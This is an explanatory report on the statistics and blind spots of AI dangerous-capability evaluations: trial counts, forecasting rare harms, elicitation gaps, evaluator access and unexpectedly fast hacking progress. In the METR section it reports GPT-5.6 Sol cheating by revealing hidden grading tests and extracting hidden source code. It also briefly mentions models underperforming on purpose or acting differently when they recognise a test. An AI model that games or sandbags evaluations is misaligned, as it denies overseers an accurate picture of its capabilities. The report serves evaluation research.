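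A sequential test compares how well two success rates explain the results so far, such as the tolerated 1% and a much lower 0.1%. Each clean trial favours the lower rate by a factor of about 1.009, and each success favours the higher rate by a factor of ten. Suppose testers accept a 5% risk of clearing a model at the higher rate and a 10% risk of failing one at the lower rate. Under the standard version of the test, they can clear the model once the evidence favours the lower rate by 18 to 1. That takes 320 trials if all are clean, compared with 473 for the fixed test that allows one success. A success along the way raises the number of clean trials needed by about 254.

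Testers have to set the stopping rule before they begin. If they run five batches of 299 trials and report only the one with the fewest successes, a model with a 1% success rate has about a 22% chance of showing no successes in the reported batch.

Testing for several capabilities also raises the chance of missing one. If a model has a 1% success rate at each of 20 dangerous tasks, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least one of the 299-trial tests without a success, purely by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of 5% among the 20 tests, leaving 0.25% for each. The developer then needs 597 trials without a success for each capability, or 11,940 in all. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes method, which is less strict when several results are strong at once.

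Whether a developer needs the correction depends on how it uses the results. If it drops the biology safeguards because the biology test was clean, and the hacking safeguards because the hacking test was clean, it needs the correction, because each test adds another chance of wrongly dropping a safeguard. But if it drops safeguards only when all 20 tests are clean, a model with a 1% success rate on even one capability must pass the test for that capability, and its chance of passing is at most 5% without any correction. This rule also fails most harmless models. A model with a 0.1% success rate on everything would pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 times, so the developer would have to run longer tests that allow a few successes.

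Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported a capability as absent after too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. Kaur calculated that a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a well-known safety test with 313 prompts, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, another well-known test. Even on the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, with 2,100 questions, the chance is 12%. If the rate is 1%, seven of the eight sets are large enough to detect it reliably. Kaur assumed these rates instead of measuring them, and some of the sets test knowledge or needless refusals, so the figures are a better guide to the tests' size than to their quality.

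### Forecasting from small samples

When a model fails a trial, testers can also estimate how likely it was to succeed. A model that refuses a request may have had a 1 in 100 chance of answering it, or a 1 in a billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate this chance for each request and use the highest values to forecast what would happen with many more requests.

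They found that the highest chances of a harmful answer rise fairly regularly with the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 gets one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. In their method, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the worst request in 10,000 should get a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer can make this forecast even if the model refused every request in the test.

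Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence, and their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

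Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any answers. Useful instructions can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a smaller test that sampled answers repeatedly and checked each for a key ingredient. In that test, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

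They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, and they assumed that later requests would resemble the earlier ones, but a determined attacker will change tactics after a refusal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to measure very small chances. Its method steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering. If steering makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Both methods suit answers that a model could give but usually withholds. Estimating a tiny chance of success at hours of hacking would take much more computation.

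### What the calculations assume

All these trial counts assume independent trials. But testers often write many versions of a few tasks, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. With 12 groups of 25 trials and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. The testers can then claim a rate below roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends methods that model the correlation directly.

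Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, shows why readers need to know what a company counted as a trial. The model gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often a user would get a harmful answer.

Experts trying to break a model's defences learn from each attempt, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. One trial can still be strong evidence. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure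 cuts the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says that companies often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

The trials also have to represent how people will use the model. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 requests from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. This is weak evidence about misuse, because real attackers may write prompts much like those in the tests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show that the number of tests needed to support a claim about a whole family of tasks depends on how far apart the environments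 in the family are.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends relying less on fixed test sets and more on uplift studies, like the biology trial with 153 novices. But that trial was too small to rule out a large effect, so uplift studies, though more realistic, can leave a developer with even less statistical certainty than fixed test sets.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by choosing tasks that are easier than the real one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes proxy tasks that include easier parts of a dangerous activity. A model that can't exploit a flaw in a small practice program probably can't exploit one in a well-defended browser, even if the practice program isn't typical of real targets. But models master the easier task first, and the test can then no longer show that the dangerous capability is absent,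 although the models may still be far from dangerous.

### When a test stops separating models

A test can stop showing differences in capability between models well below a score of 100%. OpenAI gave its models o1 and o3 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. When the organisation that created the test later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version had become saturated and hidden o3's improvement over o1.

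METR (2026) had a more serious version of this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

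| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom.

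To rule out danger, a developer should use the scoring that makes the model look most capable, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. For Sol, this scoring gives a figure of over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgement was probably reasonable for Sol, but relying on the trend could lead evaluators to misjudge a model that departs from it.

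METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. It said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the work as formal oversight.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that confidence in claims that a model lacks a capability should fall as the model's results approach the danger threshold. Developers would then rely on such claims least for their strongest models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, concluding that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

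### Whether developers' reports support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch site, found in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that developers' 2025 reports often ruled out dangerous capabilities with little explanation. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but didn't explain why it thought the models couldn't yet do so or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest safety, but the company didn't publish the threshold it used.

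Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In its next report, it wrote that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, but it didn't mention the earlier warning. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protection as a precaution, but cleared the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 for release without it.

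The number of attempts can also greatly change a result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, and about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. For comparison, a model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded in any of ten tries, because it expected a 10% success rate to be easy to raise. It later gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

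Stein-Perlman admits to picking the worst examples of weak testing, but a more systematic review found similar gaps. Reed and colleagues graded the biology and chemistry sections of the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Under it, a report should state, among other things, which results would rule a capability in or out, how many times the company ran the test, how uncertain the scores are, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong.

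All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none gave conditions that would falsify its conclusions, sample questions or a full description of how testers drew out the model's abilities. Google DeepMind published the uncertainty in its virology score but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. This comparison looks much less reassuring than Google DeepMind's own chart, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models.

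STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a bad test. The reports also predate the standard. In a preliminary 2026 review of nine company documents, Kaur still found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for related trials. But her sample included the old Claude 2 report, so it doesn't reflect only current practice.

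Companies have since become more open about the limits of their tests. Anthropic, for example, expressed doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 and called in November for better statistical reporting. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers should account for statistical uncertainty and use suitable baselines when they analyse results.

Kaur proposes that before testing a model, developers state the type of harm, the number of independent trials and the smallest effect they want to detect. After testing, they would publish the strongest claim that the results support. For some harms, even 100,000 clean trials would be too few. In those cases, Kaur wants developers to say that no feasible number of clean trials could establish safety, and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

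## What tests miss in the capabilities they look for

Repeating the same test can't reveal a latent capability, which may appear only with clearer instructions, different tools, more computing power or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers bring out of a model and what someone else could. Testers try to close this gap by working on each cause separately, then look for signs that more effort no longer helps.

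### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3. This test puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out the rules and wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard software, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and summarised long histories, as OpenAI designed it to do.

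The two best scores came from different settings for how hard the model reasons, so a fair comparison has to hold that setting fixed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The standard software also cost more at every setting, so a tester could have paid more for a less informative result. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard software, because it wants to compare companies on equal terms. A developer trying to rule out danger should use the higher score, because its customers can use the features that produced it.

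The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence that a test set-up can hide most of a model's ability, but they don't show how much ability tests miss in hacking or biology. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and winning them doesn't remove an obstacle to any known way of causing serious harm. None of the company thresholds described earlier depends on it.

### Prompts and tools

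A model may fail because it misunderstood what the tester wanted. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends asking for the same knowledge in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. In longer tasks, testers usually have to read the record of the model's work to find the problem. When METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, the model often finished by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes followed a poor plan to the last step and submitted the result instead of starting again. METR thought telling the models not to give up early might moderately improve their scores.

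Testers can reasonably stop rewriting prompts when several quite different ones give similar scores and the remaining failures look like real mistakes. They should use practice tasks to choose the prompt and different tasks to measure the model. Otherwise, a prompt that happened to suit a few tasks will look better than it is.

Measured gains from better scaffolds range from none to large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models on 139 questions that required browsing, reading files and similar work. Each model attempted the questions with three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, a team of planner, actor and reviewer, and a version that wrote a full plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffold by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points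 when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. One independent researcher ran the study, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. Either way, a tester who used only the worst combination would have missed the ability.

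For coding, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by no more than 8 points, although the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. METR compared its own general scaffolds with the companies' specialised ones and found no significant difference in time horizon. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold about half the time with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so only 14.5% of the time with GPT-5.

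METR had spent years improving its scaffolds, so its result mainly shows that there may be little to gain beyond a good scaffold on such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo improved sharply with Naptime, but from a much weaker set-up. A tester can try scaffolds built by different people and stop when new ones no longer raise the best score. This is probably the best test available, but it fails if all the scaffolds lack the same useful tool.

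### Computing budgets

A model that works for longer can check its results, recover from mistakes and try another approach. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, Britain's AISI and the security firm Irregular report that recent models make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

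McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended this work beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger compute budgets than most testers use. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarised earlier work when the record grew too long.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, points |
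|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models. The gains on the software tests were small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on those two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving within the usual budget, which is small. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying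 out an attack. If so, testers who use a small budget are more likely to miss an ability in hacking than an ability to advise somebody on laboratory work.

Models also do better with feedback on their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Hackers get this kind of feedback much sooner than novices in a laboratory do. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates what a user who doesn't know the answer could get.

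The token budget had its largest effect on AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task models can handle. AISI's *80% time horizon* is like METR's measure, but uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI found that the tokens a task requires grow roughly in line with the time it takes a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that show how far a new model has advanced.

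METR found a much smaller effect in software work. When it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. But METR started from a budget more than three times AISI's lower one and tested an older model, and many of its tasks didn't involve hacking. The two results are compatible, and METR's is only weak evidence that a larger budget would do little to help a model like Astra with hacking.

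McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a score has levelled off by looking at the last doubling of the budget. If improvement at that rate would add less than one point for a tenfold increase in budget, they count the remaining growth as weak. A score that rose from 40% to 42% in the last doubling has not levelled off, since it is still rising by 6.6 points per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the study's limit, as were all ten that AISI had tested on its main set of hacking tasks, so their scores are minimum estimates.

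The rule is sensitive to luck. It requires the last doubling to add less than about 0.3 points, which allows at most one extra success in 500 runs when a model attempts each of 100 tasks five times. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this study, so one late success would add 1.7 points. Even a flat curve is ambiguous, because the model may have reached its limit, run out of harder tasks to solve, or hit a restriction in the test software.

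Irregular proposes a more practical guide, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 runs at each of three spending levels. At $2 a run one succeeds, at $10 eight do and at $40 ten do, so the costs per success are $200, $125 and $400. A tester watching expenses would not go above $10 a run. That limit is sensible for estimating what ordinary criminals would find worthwhile, but not for ruling out danger, since a state might be willing to pay $400 for a working attack.

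### Refusals and missing training

Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions on a biology test and answers 75% of the rest correctly. It scores 45%, although it may know much more. Testers can't use the 75% instead, because the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the others. They need a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, with the filters on its answers switched off. OpenAI gave METR access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to the model's unedited reasoning, which can help testers tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. Testers have dealt with refusals well enough when the model tries every task and they can see how it went wrong.

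A model without safety training may still not have learned to apply what it knows to a dangerous task, so testers can fine-tune it on examples of that task or a safe substitute. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers' testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested versions without safety training, but none of the seven reported fine-tuning a model for a dangerous task. Some may have done so since, or without reporting it.

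The best check on fine-tuning would start with an ability that testers know a model has but no longer shows, and measure how much of it fine-tuning brings back. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite research in which changing a model's internal workings let testers uncover dangerous abilities that questioning had missed entirely. That supports deeper testing, but before treating a poor result after fine-tuning as reassuring, a developer would also need to know how often fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability the model has.

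Testers can fine-tune a model on more and more examples until it stops improving on tasks it hasn't seen, but this may teach a new ability instead of revealing an old one. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement, the ability was probably already there, but if it takes tens of thousands, the testers may have created it. For misuse, it matters more whether an attacker could afford the same training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the method also needs examples, so it can't bring out a way of attacking software that no person has discovered. If a model deliberately underperforms, or behaves differently because it recognises a test, all of these extra efforts may still miss some of what it can do.

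### Gains after training and release

In 2023, before most of today's scaffolds existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement as each technique. It was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. The models are old, but the method of comparison is still useful because it shows how a modest change to the software can improve performance as much as using a much larger model.

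In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the test's public games with the official software and 38.3% after two changes. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, neither of which was a new technique. With these changes, Sol also used about a sixth as many output tokens.

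OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher score and ran the comparison itself, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the explanation credible. Both settings were already part of ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI says the low scores puzzled it until it looked into them. A developer can therefore have the right method and fail to notice that its testers aren't using it.

Nobody can test a model with a technique that doesn't exist yet, so no amount of testing before release can rule out capabilities that later techniques might reveal. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can repeat its tests when better methods appear and tighten the safeguards. It can't do the same once it has published the model's weights, so it has to allow for later gains in capability before release.

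### From a measured score to a safety margin

Companies already leave margins below their thresholds, but a margin is only reliable if the company has accurately estimated how much its tests understate a model's capabilities. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its 80% time horizon in hacking reaches 40 hours. The developer tests a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and measures a horizon of 2 hours, a twentieth of the threshold.

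AISI's results suggest that a larger budget could multiply that figure by seven. The developer also continues to improve the model between tests, and the two gains multiply. AISI had earlier estimated that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every three months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

| Increase from better elicitation | Time until next test | Horizon to plan for | Below 40 hours? |
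|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 hours | Yes |
| None | 6 months | 8 hours | Yes |
| 7 times | None | 14 hours | Yes |
| 7 times | 6 months | 56 hours | No |
| 7 times | 3 months | 28 hours | Yes |
| 10.5 times | 3 months | 42 hours | No |

The elicitation gap or six months of progress alone would leave the model well below the threshold, but together they put it above. Testing every three months brings it back below, unless better tools lengthen the horizon by another 50%, as in the last row. To stay below the threshold, the developer should act at a measured score of about 1 hour 26 minutes with tests every six months, or 2 hours 51 minutes with tests every three. Allowing for sampling error would lower both figures.

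If past progress came partly from better scaffolds, the growth rate already includes some of the future elicitation gain, and the developer must avoid counting that part twice. The developer also can't use the worst plausible figure for everything, because that would put almost every model above the threshold. As with the break-even detection rate, the right amount of caution depends on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake would be.

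METR made a real calculation of this sort for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It started from the model's measured 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and extrapolated using OpenAI's past rate of improvement, allowing for the company having had similar models before release. It then took a figure near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which is about five times the measurement. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive independently on resources it had acquired.

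METR also checked how much its set-up might have led it to underestimate the model. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. The model seemed to do worse in Codex than in METR's own scaffold, and it gained only modestly from budgets above 5 million tokens. These checks make a large underestimate less likely. But if METR had missed a 50% improvement, including it would have raised the projection to 20 hours, the limit of what METR had judged safe.

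METR also had reason to expect its tests to overstate practical ability, because agents usually do better on its tasks than in messier work. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. The test set-up can still understate the best possible score, and the developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out. It is also unclear whether METR's projection held, because cheating left METR without a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

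### What outside evaluators can reach

Independent evaluators often have less access to a model than the developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, though the developer may let them use a version that doesn't refuse requests. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal calculations, such as the probability it gave to each possible word. At the highest, they can inspect and change almost everything. The paper recommends the middle level for releases with large jumps in capability.

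Evaluators may also have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If each round of running tests, studying the failures and improving the scaffold takes two working days, evaluators can complete two rounds in a five-day week and ten in 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or build scaffolds suited to the model.

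Evaluators make up for some of this by relying on the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true but could not verify it. Even an honest assurance covers only what the company has noticed, and the ARC-AGI-3 case shows how easily it can miss something. For Sol, OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, an easy way to prevent that kind of mistake.

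Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its filters could leak dangerous methods, and the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal trade secrets about its design. A long evaluation also delays the release, and the developer may change the model before the evaluation ends. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. That seems right for the security risks, but these measures don't remove the delay.

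One reply is that real attackers are limited too. Most have to use the public product, with its refusals, filters and account bans, and they have little money for failed attempts. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to be better than amateurs at eliciting a model's capabilities. They doubt that evaluators can outperform states, but note that a well-equipped attacker may find it easier to do the work itself than to get it from a model no better than its own staff. That argument weakens once a model exceeds human experts or can automate attacks on a large scale.

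The reply also leaves out how long attackers have and how many of them there are. Evaluators may have a week, while attackers have as long as the model stays available. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a technique that the evaluators missed, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it, and that person can share it with the rest. Computing also gets cheaper, and if prices halve every year, a run that costs $60 now will cost $7.50 in three years.

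Testers should therefore match their effort to the attackers they want to rule out. To rule out amateurs, they should at least test with the settings every customer can use and a budget that allows for falling prices. To rule out a state that might steal the weights, they need fine-tuning, specialised tools and far more time than outside evaluators usually get. A developer that has tested only against amateurs can still have a good case for release, but the case depends on keeping the weights secure.

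## Capabilities that no test was looking for

Testers can give the model more computing power, improve the scaffold and fine-tune the model only for tasks that somebody has chosen to test. Even a developer that does all of this well can be surprised. A capability it tests for may arrive years earlier than anyone expected, or one may appear that nobody thought to test for. Capabilities that were tested separately may also combine into one that no test measured.

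A developer is better prepared for some of these surprises than for others. If hacking ability appears earlier than expected, the developer already has a threshold, a test and a planned response, and mainly lacks time. If an unlisted capability appears, it has none of these. If capabilities combine, the model may be dangerous even if every test result is reassuring. The evidence for early arrival is much stronger than for the other two.

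### When a listed capability arrives early

Britain's AI Security Institute has repeatedly underestimated how fast models were improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded both" trends.

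AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about 4.9 doublings, or more than three years at the November rate and almost two years at the February rate. About eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt. The comparison is rough because there were only six tasks and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI also couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

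The February estimate had looked fairly solid. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. But these checks show only that the trend fitted past data well, and they don't guarantee that the next model will follow it.

AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

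A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it had improved at this range, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But it also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a developer tests one version of a model and then keeps training it, the later version can therefore have capabilities the developer didn't expect.

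Neither range had active defenders, so AISI spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above about 78% by the method used earlier for unbroken failures. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

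AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to pass until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

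Some of this surprise may come from how the test was set up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, that nobody was responding to the attack, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

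Sceptics have a reasonable reply to alarm about such results. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched that model on a range of hacking tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence that a new capability doesn't immediately lead to harm, but weaker evidence about the capability itself.

Forecasters have also been surprised by AI progress outside hacking. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) to predict progress in AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities they had assigned to outcomes that had occurred by mid-2025.

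| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Fast progress in AI would make all four of these outcomes more likely, so they count as less than four separate mistakes. None of them is dangerous in itself, but a later study by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), covered a capability that might be. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this before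 2030, but further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team in 2025.

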